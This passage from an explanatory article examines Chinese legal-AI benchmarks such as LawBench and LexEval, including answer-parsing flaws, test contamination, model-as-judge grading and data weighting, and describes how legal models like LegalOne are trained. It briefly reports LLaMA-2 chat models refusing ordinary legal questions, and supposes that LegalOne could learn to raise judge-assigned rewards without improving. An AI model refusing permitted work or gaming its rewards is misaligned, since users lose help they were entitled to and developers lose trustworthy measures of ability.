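Scores also depend on answering habits. XVERSE-13B, a middling general model, got the highest score on legal change in the 2024 test, 22.7%, after seeing three worked examples. Without them it scored 12.0%.

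### When the program cannot read the answer

LawBench lets models reply in their own words, and a program searches the reply for an answer. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B and a model writes "A was correct before the amendment, but now it is B", the program finds two options and marks the reply wrong. The program finds article numbers by splitting the reply at a Chinese punctuation mark used in lists and keeping only the first number in each piece. A model that correctly names Articles 264 and 52 but joins them with "and" would get credit only for Article 264, and its F1 would drop from 1 to 0.67.

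Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their rules sometimes fail. For most tasks they report an "abstention rate", the share of replies in which the program finds no answer, either because the model refused or because its reply was in the wrong form. They found that the chat versions of LLaMA-2, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, sometimes refused legal questions and lost points as a result. Those lost points reflect the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge of law.

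The abstention rate gives a rough idea of how much a score could understate what a model can do. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly and the program finds no answer in another 30%, the model might have scored anywhere from 20% to 50% had it always replied properly. The top of this range can also be too low, because a reply that mentions two options counts as wrong, not as an abstention.

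Prompt format can greatly affect a model's score. When three worked examples were added to the prompt, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's score on recognising legal elements in LexEval rose from 2.8% to 75.4%. The model could evidently do most of the task already, but the original format had hidden this. Its score on legal rules also rose, from 9.3%, which is below chance, to 25.8%, which is about chance. That gain shows only that the model had started making valid guesses.

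Long documents can also lower a model's score even when it has the ability being tested. LexEval's questions on similar cases average 4,502 characters, more than some of the models could take in, so the software cut text from the middle. A model may have failed to match two cases because it never received the relevant part of one.

### Fuzi-Mingcha's reading score

Contamination inflates scores. On LawBench's reading-comprehension task, the legal model Fuzi-Mingcha scored 97.59, while the five other models in the paper's main comparison scored between 39 and 57. Fei and colleagues suspect contamination because the model did much worse on other tasks. It scored 18.6, for example, on sorting legal inquiries by topic, which is task 2-4. (The paper's text also calls the reading-comprehension task 2-4, but its table lists it as 2-5.)

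Fuzi-Mingcha had probably seen at least some of the test questions with their answers. Legitimate training could explain part of its lead, since its developers fine-tuned it on supervised legal datasets, which may have included the training questions from the same competition. Those questions would have taught it to answer with a short phrase copied from the judgment, which the scoring rewards. But 97.59 seems too high for this alone, because even careful readers will sometimes choose slightly different phrases.

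LexEval's results suggest the same thing. Fuzi-Mingcha scored 61.0% on LexEval's reading questions, which come from a later round of the competition, while ChatGLM, the general model it was built on, scored 74.0%. This comparison isn't decisive, because LexEval's questions are multiple choice, a format Fuzi-Mingcha handles badly. A fairer test would use new judgments and keep the original answer format.

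One suspect score was enough to change which legal model ranked best. Fuzi-Mingcha averaged 33.05 over LawBench's 20 tasks, and ChatLaw-13B averaged 32.76. Fuzi-Mingcha would have fallen behind if it had scored below about 92 on reading comprehension.

### Public questions and private training data

Li and colleagues tried to limit leakage in LexEval by avoiding datasets that developers had already used heavily, such as the general Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and by commissioning new questions. But more than half of the tasks still reuse public material, and the new questions have been online since 2024. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) warns that this reuse may make the results less fair and reliable.

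Haitao Li is the first author of both the LexEval and LegalOne papers, so LegalOne's developers knew the benchmark well. The LegalOne paper lists filtering steps for continued pretraining that remove duplicates and low-quality text, but none that compares the training text with the test questions. The team restricted legal documents to the past five years, which should have excluded most of the judgments behind the CAIL 2018 tasks. It would not have excluded exam questions reprinted in a recent textbook, or anything the base model had already learnt.

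Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write Chinese judgments, uses published court decisions and cannot rule out that models were trained on them, especially when developers keep their training data secret. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (2026), an audit of Chinese case-search benchmarks, reports that two of the systems it tested had been trained on one of the test collections. It could not verify that any of the main systems was free of such contamination, so it limits its claims to the benchmarks themselves.

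### Changing the questions

Testers can look for contamination without seeing the training data by changing a question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed legal example, using SARA, the collection of American tax cases.

The first test was a recognition quiz. A model had to pick an original SARA case from a list that also contained three slightly reworded copies and "none of the above". Models often choose certain positions in a list more than others, so the researchers put the original in positions that the model tended to choose less often and corrected for chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of correct picks and *p*ₑ is how often the model would choose that position anyway, the contamination estimate is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ). The estimates ranged from 24.5–29% for GPT-4o to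 90.5–92% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model might also pick the original because it reads more naturally than the copies, so the estimates are not a direct count of memorised cases.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues then changed the figures in the cases, in the tax rules, or in both. For questions without arithmetic, they changed only the wording. These are the averages for the 12 models they tested:

| Type of question | Original (%) | New figures in case (%) | New figures in rules (%) | Both (%) | New wording only (%) |
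|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with arithmetic | 93 | 83 | 83 | 78 | |
| Exact amount of tax | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 | |
| Yes or no, without arithmetic | 89 | | | | 88 |

The models did well on reworded questions and less well on questions with new numbers. GPT-5's score on yes-or-no questions dropped from 98% to 73% when both sets of figures changed, while GPT-4o, which had the lowest contamination estimate, stayed at 80%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates leading models' performance.

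That conclusion is probably too strong. GPT-4o worked out the exact tax in only 10% of the original cases, so its 80% on yes-or-no questions can't have depended much on calculation, and changing the figures should have had little effect on it. The changed questions may also be harder or contain mistakes. Nine of the strongest models all scored between 83% and 86% when either the case or the rules changed, which suggests that something in the questions limited them all. The exact-tax questions are better evidence, because a model can hardly guess a precise sum, and the average score on them fell by only two to nine points. Contamination may well explain some of these models' success, but they kept most of their ability to calculate tax when the case or the rules changed.

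Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found a bigger drop with new wording. They used MMLU, a general benchmark covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4o rewrite questions to describe key terms instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models on law fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. But the sample had only about 17 law questions, so the drop amounts to three or four questions per model. The model also has to work out what each description refers to, and in law a loose description can change the right answer.

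Reddy and Karmakar's results for DeepSeek-R1 may be another case where the scoring program couldn't read the answers. The model scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above chance, although it was among the strong models in the LexEval rerun. It also never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly in 513 questions. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memory, but a program that couldn't read the model's replies would produce the same zeros.

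LexEval and LawBench need tests like these. Changing the amounts, dates and article numbers in their existing questions would take little work, and legal experts could check the new answers.

### Who grades legal writing?

In 2024, LexEval scored its four writing tasks by ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap that also gives high marks to misquoted statutes. Baichuan-7B, a small raw model with no chat training, scored highest of the 38 models at writing a court's analysis of a case, with 30.4 against GPT-4's 16.0. Another raw model, InternLM-7B, scored 28.8, but its chat version scored 2.6. Raw models simply continue a text, and Chinese judgments are full of stock phrases, so these models probably scored well by sounding like a court. Li and colleagues accept that ROUGE-L may not measure legal performance accurately.

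For the 2026 rerun, Li and colleagues replaced it with a general model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which grades each answer. This is an improvement because a model can give credit for a correct paraphrase, but the judge may also favour answers in its own style. The highest writing score, 73.5, went to a version of the judge, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 with 72.9. That version's LexEval average is 69.5, ahead of Qwen3-Max's 68.8, but without the writing tasks Qwen3-Max would lead by 69.2 to 68.6. These scores don't prove that the judge is biased, but a second judge from another company would help to test for it.

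LegalOne may benefit from the same preference, because a version of the judge also wrote part of its training text. The judge might also miss an invented provision unless the grading prompt supplied the correct one, since the version in the test averaged only 58.3% on the memorisation tasks. Lawyers could check a sample of its grades, much as Dai and colleagues had experts compare court reasoning for LAiW.

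The change in grading also makes averages from different papers incomparable. GPT-4 averaged 23.2 on the writing tasks under ROUGE-L, while GPT-4o averaged 63.9 with the model as judge. If GPT-4o had also scored 23.2 on these tasks, its overall LexEval average would be 55.2 instead of 62.3. So the new grading alone could account for about seven of the ten points by which GPT-4o beats GPT-4's 2024 average. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a paper on another Chinese legal model, still lists ROUGE-L for these tasks, so its LexEval averages shouldn't be compared with LegalOne's.

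### What goes into an average

GPT-4's published LexEval average of 52.4 is the plain mean of its 23 task scores. A level with more tasks therefore counts for more:

| Level | Tasks | Share of the average | GPT-4's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 3 | 13% | 27.8 |
| Understanding | 5 | 22% | 79.8 |
| Logic inference | 6 | 26% | 59.9 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 9% | 37.5 |
| Generation | 4 | 17% | 23.2 |
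| Ethics | 3 | 13% | 65.4 |

GPT-4's average would be 48.9 if all six levels counted equally and 51.4 if every question counted equally. The right weights depend on what the model will be used for, so no single average is correct. A firm that reviews documents may care mostly about understanding, while a member of the public asking for advice needs a model that knows the current rules.

GPT-4 ranked first in 2024 whether or not the levels were weighted equally. Equal weights would lower the score of the runner-up, Qwen-14B-Chat, from 48.6 to 44.2. Anyone who compared GPT-4's equal-weight score of 48.9 with Qwen's 48.6 would wrongly conclude that the two models were about equal.

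LawBench gives memorisation even less weight, since only two of its 20 tasks test it. GPT-4 averaged 52.35 across all tasks, but would average 47.9 if the three levels were weighted equally. A model could lose much of its knowledge of the law with little change in its LawBench average.

Averaging within a level can be just as misleading. Qwen3-Max's memorisation average of 58.5% in the 2026 rerun combines near-perfect scores on rules with 18.7% on legal change, so it understates the model's knowledge of rules and overstates its knowledge of legal change.

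### Are the levels separate abilities?

Scores at different levels rise and fall together in LexEval, as they do in LexGenius. Across the 38 models in the 2024 results, average scores correlate at 0.76 for memorisation and understanding, 0.83 for memorisation and inference, and 0.91 for understanding and inference. Differences in the models' general strength could again explain much of this, and many of the weak models also couldn't answer in the right format at any level.

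The correlations are lower among models of similar strength. For the seven general models that averaged above 68 in the 2026 rerun, they are 0.12, 0.42 and 0.60 respectively. The levels may be easier to tell apart once every model can follow instructions. But seven models are far too few to be sure, and their understanding scores differ by only about three points, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

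Differences between levels can also come from the prompt, and a difference that reverses when the prompt changes is poor evidence about what a model can do. Without worked examples, the legal model HanFei scored higher on inference (56.0% on predicting articles) than on understanding (25.0% on reading comprehension). With three examples, the order reversed, with 28.5% on predicting articles and 58.0% on reading comprehension.

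Factor analysis could help test whether the levels reflect distinct abilities, by estimating how many underlying abilities are needed to explain which models get which questions right. If the levels do reflect distinct abilities, questions from the same level should group together. They might instead group by format, with single-answer questions in one group and multiple-answer questions in another. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published the individual answers that Li and colleagues collected from 38 models on LexEval's 19 multiple-choice tasks, but without a factor analysis. Many of those models are closely related, such as the many versions of LLaMA, so they provide less independent evidence than 38 unrelated models would.

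An experiment can separate two abilities more directly by doing one step for the model. In their tax study, Kordjamshidi and colleagues had models translate each case into a formal program, while a conventional solver applied rules that people had already coded. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original exact-tax questions rose from 10% to 82%. It had understood most of the cases well enough to describe them formally but could not apply the rules and do the arithmetic by itself. GPT-5 improved only from 80% to 83%, so calculation was not its main difficulty.

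## How a model is specialised in law

Kordjamshidi and colleagues improved GPT-4o's answers by giving it a solver, which left its parameters unchanged. Legal specialisation, as meant here, changes the parameters. Developers usually do this in two or three stages, each better suited to teaching some things than others.

### Changing the model or changing its input

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, describe a system that combines further training with search. LuWen is the general model Baichuan-7B, trained further on Chinese legal text. It appears to be the model that LawBench lists as Wisdom-Interrogatory. Its developers also connected it to a search system with six collections: laws, document templates, textbooks, cases, past exam questions, and common legal questions with answers. When a user asks a question, a program picks the relevant collections, searches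 them by keyword and by meaning, and adds the results to the prompt.

The database is easier to update than the model's own knowledge. If the legislature amends an article, the developers can replace one entry instead of training the model further. But the database would also work with the original Baichuan-7B, so a good score for the whole system doesn't show that the legal training helped. A test that reuses exam questions from 2016 to 2020 could be even less informative, because the system could look up the answers in its exam collection.

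A legal prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *LEGALMIDM* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) specialised Mi:dm, a Korean and English model from the telecoms company KT, in Korean law. It also tested a standing instruction that told the model to act as a legal adviser. Before any legal training, adding the instruction lowered the average grade on legal tasks from 6.99 to 6.81. Legal training without the instruction raised it to 7.65.

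### Which stage should affect which level

Continued pretraining should raise memorisation scores most directly. If "Article 264" often comes before the provision on theft in the training text, the model becomes a little more likely to produce that provision after the number. Continued pretraining can also improve the model's handling of legal language, which should help with understanding.

Supervised fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. According to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models learn new facts slowly at this stage and make more factual errors as they learn them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned general models on 8,000 facts that the models had already learned and 8,000 that were new to them. The models learned the question-and-answer format in the first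 pass or two through the data. They learned the new facts later, and as they did, their accuracy on other facts they had already learned fell by about 15 percentage points. Training only on already-learned facts caused no such fall.

The damage was greater when the new names resembled names the model had already learned. Invented names that sounded like real places caused a lot of forgetting, while random identifiers caused almost none. The facts were simple, such as the capital of a state, but the same problem may be especially likely with statutes, because many provisions share most of their wording.

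Fine-tuning should therefore help less with memorisation than with understanding and inference, where a model has to follow instructions and use the text it is given. It can still raise a memorisation score without adding knowledge, by teaching the model the right answer format.

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces at least occasionally. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied reinforcement learning on small models they had trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models right more often on the first attempt, but didn't increase the share of problems they could solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement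 learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, did extend their ability.

Reinforcement learning carried the models' skills over to a new setting when examples of that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when there were almost none. If law works similarly, reinforcement learning can help a model apply unjust enrichment more reliably, but it is unlikely to teach the doctrine to a model whose pretraining data did not include it.

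Some developers skip legal pretraining and rely on the general model's existing knowledge. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes a Chinese legal model made by fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, then applying reinforcement learning. The evidence above suggests that this method should help with reasoning more than with recall.

### Mid-training and the learning rate

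LegalOne went through all three stages. Li and colleagues started from raw Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on about 100 billion tokens of text, 40% general and 60% legal. The legal text included statutes, judgments, textbooks and academic papers. They also used a much larger Qwen3 model to explain legal scholarship step by step and rephrase passages in different styles. Seeing a rule in several wordings may help a model learn the rule itself, but it doesn't help the model recite the exact text.

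The main technical difficulty was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, and a model that resumes at that low rate absorbs new material slowly. Li and colleagues therefore raised it again, to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Their analysis shows why this is risky. If η is the learning rate, one update on legal text changes the model's loss (its prediction error) on older material by roughly:

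change in old loss ≈ −η*a* + ½η²*c*

Here *a* measures how well the update for the legal text suits the old text, and *c* measures how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of the update. If *a* is negative, the two kinds of text pull the parameters in opposite directions, and a higher rate raises the old loss more. Even a helpful update can raise the old loss if the rate is too high, because the second term grows with the square of the rate. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *c* = 100, a rate of 0.01 lowers the old loss by 0.005, but a rate of 0.04 raises it by 0.04.

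Raising the learning rate can harm a model even if the training text stays the same. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), raising the rate while training on the original collection temporarily increased the loss by 0.1. Switching to a different collection as well as raising the rate increased it by 0.35. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the old training text with the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay let very small models learn Spanish at a high learning rate without the decline in English that such a rate otherwise caused.

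Li and colleagues didn't have Qwen's original training data to replay, so they used text with low perplexity instead, meaning text that the model predicts well. Such text is probably similar to text the model has already learnt. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

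To test the idea, researchers divided 10 billion tokens of legal text into three groups by perplexity and trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them in four arrangements. They used Chinese Wikipedia to check what the model was forgetting. Training only on the least familiar (highest-perplexity) group did lasting damage, and training was especially unstable while the learning rate was rising.

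Their final method ties the choice of text to the learning rate. Let α be the current rate divided by its peak. The share of the most familiar text is then:

share = 0.2 × e^(5(1 − α)) ÷ [0.2 × e^(5(1 − α)) + 0.8]

| Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Share of the most familiar text |
|---|---|
| Near 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 20% |

The model therefore sees almost only familiar text at first, and sees more unfamiliar text as the rate rises. The rise takes 2,000 updates of about 4 million tokens each, or roughly 8 billion tokens in total. The 20% in the last row is separate from the 40% of general text in the corpus, because a legal document can also have low perplexity.

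That overlap is also a weakness of the method. A routine judgment full of stock phrases is easy to predict, but training on it again will do little to preserve a model's ability in mathematics or English. The full-size experiments add or remove mid-training as a whole, so they don't show how much this sampling method helped compared with an ordinary random mixture.

### Turning judgments into worked answers

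Court judgments make awkward training examples because judges write them after reaching a decision, for readers who can fill in missing steps. Li and colleagues split recent judgments into facts, reasoning and decision, and linked the judgments to the statutes cited in them. They used this material to create tasks such as deriving the reasoning from the facts. They also had a general-purpose model invent questions that litigants, lawyers and judges might ask, and collected real questions from legal advice websites.

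A general model then worked through each problem in separate steps. To predict a judgment, it established the facts, identified the issue, retrieved the rule, applied it and reached a conclusion. At each step it could consult a legal database and instructions from legal professionals. Another prompt merged the steps into one continuous argument, and a general model graded the result from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including logic and consistency. Li and colleagues discarded any example graded below 7. The final set contained 500,000 examples, including general ones they added.

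These examples should mainly improve inference, since they show how to get from facts to a result. Li and colleagues expect that rewriting the answers to hide their sources will reduce invented citations. But if a provision is new to the model, the example trains it to state something it hasn't learned, and Kaplan and colleagues found that models forget other facts in this situation. Mid-training reduces this risk by teaching the model more law beforehand. This may partly explain why the smallest LegalOne model fell behind Qwen's official version after fine-tuning alone but overtook it when mid-training came first.

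Jang and colleagues compared fine-tuning examples that left the statute out, put it in the question, or made the model produce it as part of the answer. Making the model produce the statute gave slightly more word overlap with the reference texts on document tasks, but multiple-choice accuracy was 56%, against 64% without the statute and 65% with it in the question. There were only 100 multiple-choice questions, so the gap could be partly chance. They chose to put the statute in the question, which trains a model to use a text it receives, whereas LegalOne's examples train the model to answer without being given one.

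Fine-tuning can also take far less computation than LegalOne's full recipe. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) adapted two general models to German law in nine to ten hours each on a single processor. It used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and adds a small trainable correction to them. With the paper's settings, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, instead of all 16.8 million.

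The training questions resemble the benchmark levels. The easiest ask what a provision says. Others are worded as a client would word them, describe a situation to which the provision applies, or combine several provisions. A general model removed poor and repetitive examples, leaving 23,905 question-and-answer pairs. Questions that combine provisions require the hardest reasoning but had the fewest examples, with only 441 pairs.

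### Five stages of reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues arranged LegalOne's reinforcement learning tasks from easy to hard:

| Task | What earns the reward | Length limit (tokens) | Nearest benchmark level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite a statute | ROUGE | 1,024 | Memorisation |
| Find all the provisions that apply to some facts | F1 | 4,096 | Logical inference |
| Answer case questions with 16 options | Accuracy | 8,192 | Understanding and logical inference |
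| Predict a judgment | Agreement with the real judgment, within 10% for quantities | About 16,000 | Logical inference |
| Draft a legal document | A rubric | About 32,000 | Generation |

The order broadly follows the benchmark levels, from memory through comprehension and reasoning to writing. The match is not exact, because LexEval counts finding the right article as inference, whereas LegalOne is trained on it before the case questions. Training on similar types of task makes higher benchmark scores more likely, even without contamination.

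The first two rewards have the weaknesses of word overlap. In the invented law on returning goods, a recitation that wrongly inserted "not" scored 0.96, so training with the first reward would encourage that error almost as strongly as the correct text. In the second task, a provision counts as correct if its ROUGE score against the right one is above 0.5. If the score is ROUGE-L, the version with "not" would pass and the accurate paraphrase, which scored 0.17, would fail.

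The third task offers 16 options, so a blind guess succeeds only about 6% of the time if each question has one correct option. This matters more in training than in a test, because a lucky guess during reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever bad reasoning came before it, rather than just adding a point to the score.

A general model compares predicted judgments with the real ones, using different instructions for civil, criminal and administrative cases. For drafting, a model trained to write rubrics lists what a good indictment, defence pleading or judgment should contain. Both rewards depend on a model's assessment, so LegalOne could learn to raise its scores without becoming better at law. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers reduced this problem in arithmetic. A program could check every step of their arithmetic problems,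 but legal reasoning is much harder to check that way.

Li and colleagues also adjusted the calculation to keep it from favouring answers of a particular length. Training subtracts a baseline, the average reward for a batch of answers, from each answer's reward and applies the difference to every token of that answer. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and a reward of 1, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and a reward of 0. With the simple average of 0.5 as the baseline, the correct answer contributes 100 × 0.5 = 50 and the wrong one 300 × −0.5 = −150, so the longer answer has more influence. LegalOne's baseline weights each reward by the answer's length, which gives 0.25, and the contributions balance at 75 and −75.

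There is no direct evidence that each stage improved the level it targeted. Li and colleagues report only overall benchmark averages after each stage and treat the five reinforcement learning tasks as one step. For example, the recitation task may have done little for recall, and most of the gain may have come from the case questions.

### How much of the training text should be legal?

Developers have chosen very different mixtures for continued pretraining:

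| Model | Legal text | General text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalOne | 60% | 40% | About 100 billion tokens |
| LegalMidm | 33% | 67% | About 2.3 billion tokens |
| LuWen | 20% | 80% | 200 gigabytes |

Wu and colleagues chose LuWen's data mixture to preserve the model's general abilities. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples, 30% of them legal. Jang and colleagues used the same share of legal data to fine-tune LegalMidm, but they also tested whether general data improves performance on legal tasks. Models trained on a mix of legal and general data did better on most legal tasks than models trained on legal data alone, both in continued pretraining and in fine-tuning.

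One explanation is that legal tasks depend on general abilities. LegalMidm's tests include summarising judgments and drafting complaints, and a model that writes worse Korean after training will do these tasks worse, however much law it has learnt. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, suggest two further reasons. A sudden change of material makes the first few updates unstable, and including general text makes the change less abrupt. A model can also overfit a small specialised collection, learning its accidental details instead of patterns that carry over to new text.

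In experiments with small models, adding general text helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much specialised data for fine-tuning. The benefit was greatest when pretraining had included little of the specialised material. When pretraining had included most of that material, adding general text didn't help and sometimes did harm. None of these experiments used legal text, but the explanation fits LegalMidm, which had only about 770 million tokens of legal text.

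The Korean result may also simply reflect more training. If the mixed version received the general text on top of all the legal text, it trained on about three times as many tokens as the legal-only version. Jang and colleagues also tested only one model, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and used 100 questions for each legal task.

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained general models on mostly American legal text, with general text making up 0%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the mixture. More general text reduced forgetting but made the models worse at predicting new legal text, which at first seems to contradict the Korean result. In this study, however, the total amount of training was fixed, so every general document replaced a legal one. Thede and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted legal text, whereas Jang and colleagues measured how well their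 model performed legal tasks. A model could be slightly worse at predicting legal text and still perform legal tasks better.

The best mixture therefore probably depends on how much legal text the developers have. With a small collection, general text helps prevent overfitting and does little harm. LegalOne had about 60 billion tokens of legal text, so overfitting was less of a risk and a larger share of legal text made sense.

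Thede and colleagues propose using the model's errors to adjust the mix of general and legal text during training. For each general passage, their program calculates how much worse the model now predicts it than the original model did. For each legal passage, it calculates how far the model still lags behind a copy trained only on legal text. The model then trains on the passages with the largest gaps. Training starts with almost no general text, because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet, and the general share reaches 19% to 32% by the end, depending on the model and subject.

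LegalOne's schedule runs in the opposite direction, starting with familiar text and reducing the share of that text as the learning rate rises. This is meant to prevent early damage, whereas the newer method repairs damage after it appears. Comparing the two on the same model and legal text would show which works better.

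## Legal models against the general models they were built from

Legal models usually beat their base models on tests of Chinese, German and American law. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the legal text, because developers who add it usually also give the model more training, practice in answering questions and worked answers from a stronger model. Any of these could raise its scores.

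### Early tests with small models

The first comparisons of legal models with their own base model used BERT, a small model from Google that learns by filling in hidden words in a text. BERT doesn't write answers, so researchers fine-tune it for one task at a time, such as sorting cases by subject. In *LEGAL-BERT*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020) trained legal versions of BERT on 12 gigabytes of European, British and American legal text. Some versions started from BERT's parameters and others were trained from scratch.

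The legal versions scored slightly higher than the general models. The gain was 0.2 points for labelling EU laws and between 1.1 and 1.8 points for finding items such as names and dates in American contracts. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the gain was 0.8 points when there were two possible labels and 2.5 points on a harder task with many.

Chalkidis and colleagues also found that the usual settings for fine-tuning BERT were poor, and that a wider search substantially improved the general model on most tasks. They used this wider search for both the general and legal models. If they had used it only for the legal models, they would have credited the legal text with gains that came from better settings.

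Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that such gains were small because the tests were too easy. They built CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 questions about holdings, the legal rules that courts apply to the facts of a case. Each question contains a passage from a judgment that cites an earlier case, and the model must pick the earlier case's holding from five options. One passage is about whether the unauthorised use of a restaurant's name would confuse customers. The correct holding concerns a company that registered a name confusingly similar to a trademark, and a wrong one concerns a failure to buy insurance. A law student got 94% right.

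BERT scored an F1 of about 60 on CaseHOLD. A version trained on about 3.5 million American decisions, with a vocabulary chosen for legal text, scored 7.2 points higher. The gains were smaller on two easier tasks, recognising sentences that overrule a precedent and classifying terms of service. Zheng and colleagues conclude that legal pretraining helps most when a task is hard and resembles the pretraining text. CaseHOLD resembles it very closely, since both the training and the test involve filling in blanks in judgments, although the researchers kept the test decisions out of the training text.

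They also warn that some earlier studies, in medicine for example, compared a general model trained for one million steps with a specialised one trained for two million. The extra training could explain part of any gain the specialised model showed.

In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach (2026) repeated the test with ModernBERT, a newer model trained on about 500 times as much text as BERT. Further training on 8.3 million American court opinions still helped, but only slightly. The smaller version's score rose from 74.8 to 76.1 on CaseHOLD and from 65.3 to 67.5 on sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject. The larger version gained 1.7 points on CaseHOLD and 0.7 on the Supreme Court task, though the second gain was within the margin of error. Even without legal training, the smaller ModernBERT came within a point of the best older legal model on CaseHOLD.

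Accepting longer documents helped more than legal training did. The original BERT accepts only 512 tokens, far fewer than most Supreme Court opinions contain, whereas ModernBERT accepts 8,192. Raising the limit from 512 to 8,192 added 8.5 points to the smaller general model's score on the Supreme Court task. It also cut the benefit of legal training from 4.7 points to 2.2, perhaps because legal knowledge had partly made up for the missing text.

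The best evidence that the legal content mattered comes from a test in which the models filled in missing legal terms. After training on American court opinions, the larger ModernBERT's first guess was right for 62% of American legal terms, up from 53%, but for terms from the European Court of Human Rights it fell from 52% to 47%. Longer training alone is unlikely to have raised one score and lowered the other.

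### LawBench: legal training or chat training?

The BERT studies fine-tune both the general and legal versions on the test task, so both learn how to answer. LawBench tests chat models without this fine-tuning, so a raw base model can score lower than a legal model simply because it doesn't answer in the required format.

In 2023, Fei and colleagues compared three legal models with the general models they were built from. All three legal models scored higher overall and gave a usable answer more often. The researchers also compared general models with their chat versions, which developers had fine-tuned on general rather than legal examples. The table shows the gains in points when the prompt included no worked examples.

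| Model and its base | Training | Memorisation | Understanding | Applying | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom-Interrogatory, from Baichuan-7B | Legal | +28.3 | +17.4 | +12.0 | +16.3 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA, from LLaMA-13B | Legal | +16.1 | +12.7 | +21.5 | +16.6 |
| ChatLaw-13B, from Ziya-LLaMA-13B | Legal | −0.9 | +8.3 | +26.8 | +14.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, from Qwen-7B | General chat | +26.3 | +17.1 | +15.7 | +17.4 |
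| InternLM-Chat-7B, from InternLM-7B | General chat | +24.1 | +23.7 | +10.2 | +18.4 |

Ordinary chat training raised Qwen's and InternLM's scores on legal tasks slightly more than legal training raised those of the three legal models. Some other general models gained far less from chat training, such as Baichuan-13B, whose chat version scored only about two points higher than the raw one. Still, a gain of 16 points over a raw model is weak evidence that a model has learnt any law.

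Part of Lawyer-LLaMA's gain over the original LLaMA may come from learning Chinese. The original LLaMA is a mainly English model, but according to Fei and colleagues, Lawyer-LLaMA's developers started from Chinese-LLaMA-13B, which already had extra training in Chinese.

ChatLaw's base, Ziya-LLaMA, had already received general chat training, which makes the comparison fairer. ChatLaw was no better than Ziya-LLaMA at memorisation. Its 26.8-point gain in applying the law comes mostly from the two prison-term tasks, and falls to 11 points without them. Ziya-LLaMA scored below 1 out of 100 on those tasks. A program that always answered "12 months" would score far higher, so Ziya-LLaMA must usually have failed to give a term at all. The two tasks also account for half of ChatLaw's overall gain.

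Wisdom-Interrogatory shows the clearest sign of legal learning. It scored 43.05 at reciting articles, while its base model scored 0.03. Chat training cannot explain most of that rise, because Qwen's and InternLM's chat versions reached only 18.5 and 14.4. When the prompt included one worked example, Wisdom-Interrogatory's lead over its base fell from 12 points to less than 3 in applying the law, but stayed above 33 in recitation. The example evidently showed the base model how to answer, which was much of what it had lacked, but could not supply the text of the statutes.

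Fei and colleagues also compared two versions of LaWGPT. For version 1.0, developers continued the pretraining of Chinese-LLaMA-7B on 500,000 judgments and then fine-tuned it on 300,000 instructions. For version 1.1, they skipped the continued pretraining and fine-tuned a stronger model, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B, on 350,000 legal questions and answers. Version 1.1 scored 9.91 overall and version 1.0 scored 1.51. Fei and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a good model on high-quality instructions works better than continuing the pretraining of a weak one.

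That is sensible advice for a developer with a small budget, but the comparison doesn't show that pretraining on judgments is useless. The two versions differ in their starting model as well as their training, and both scored so low that they probably failed to follow many of the instructions. Version 1.0 scored zero on the multiple-choice knowledge questions, where guessing would give 25%.

### LegalOne level by level

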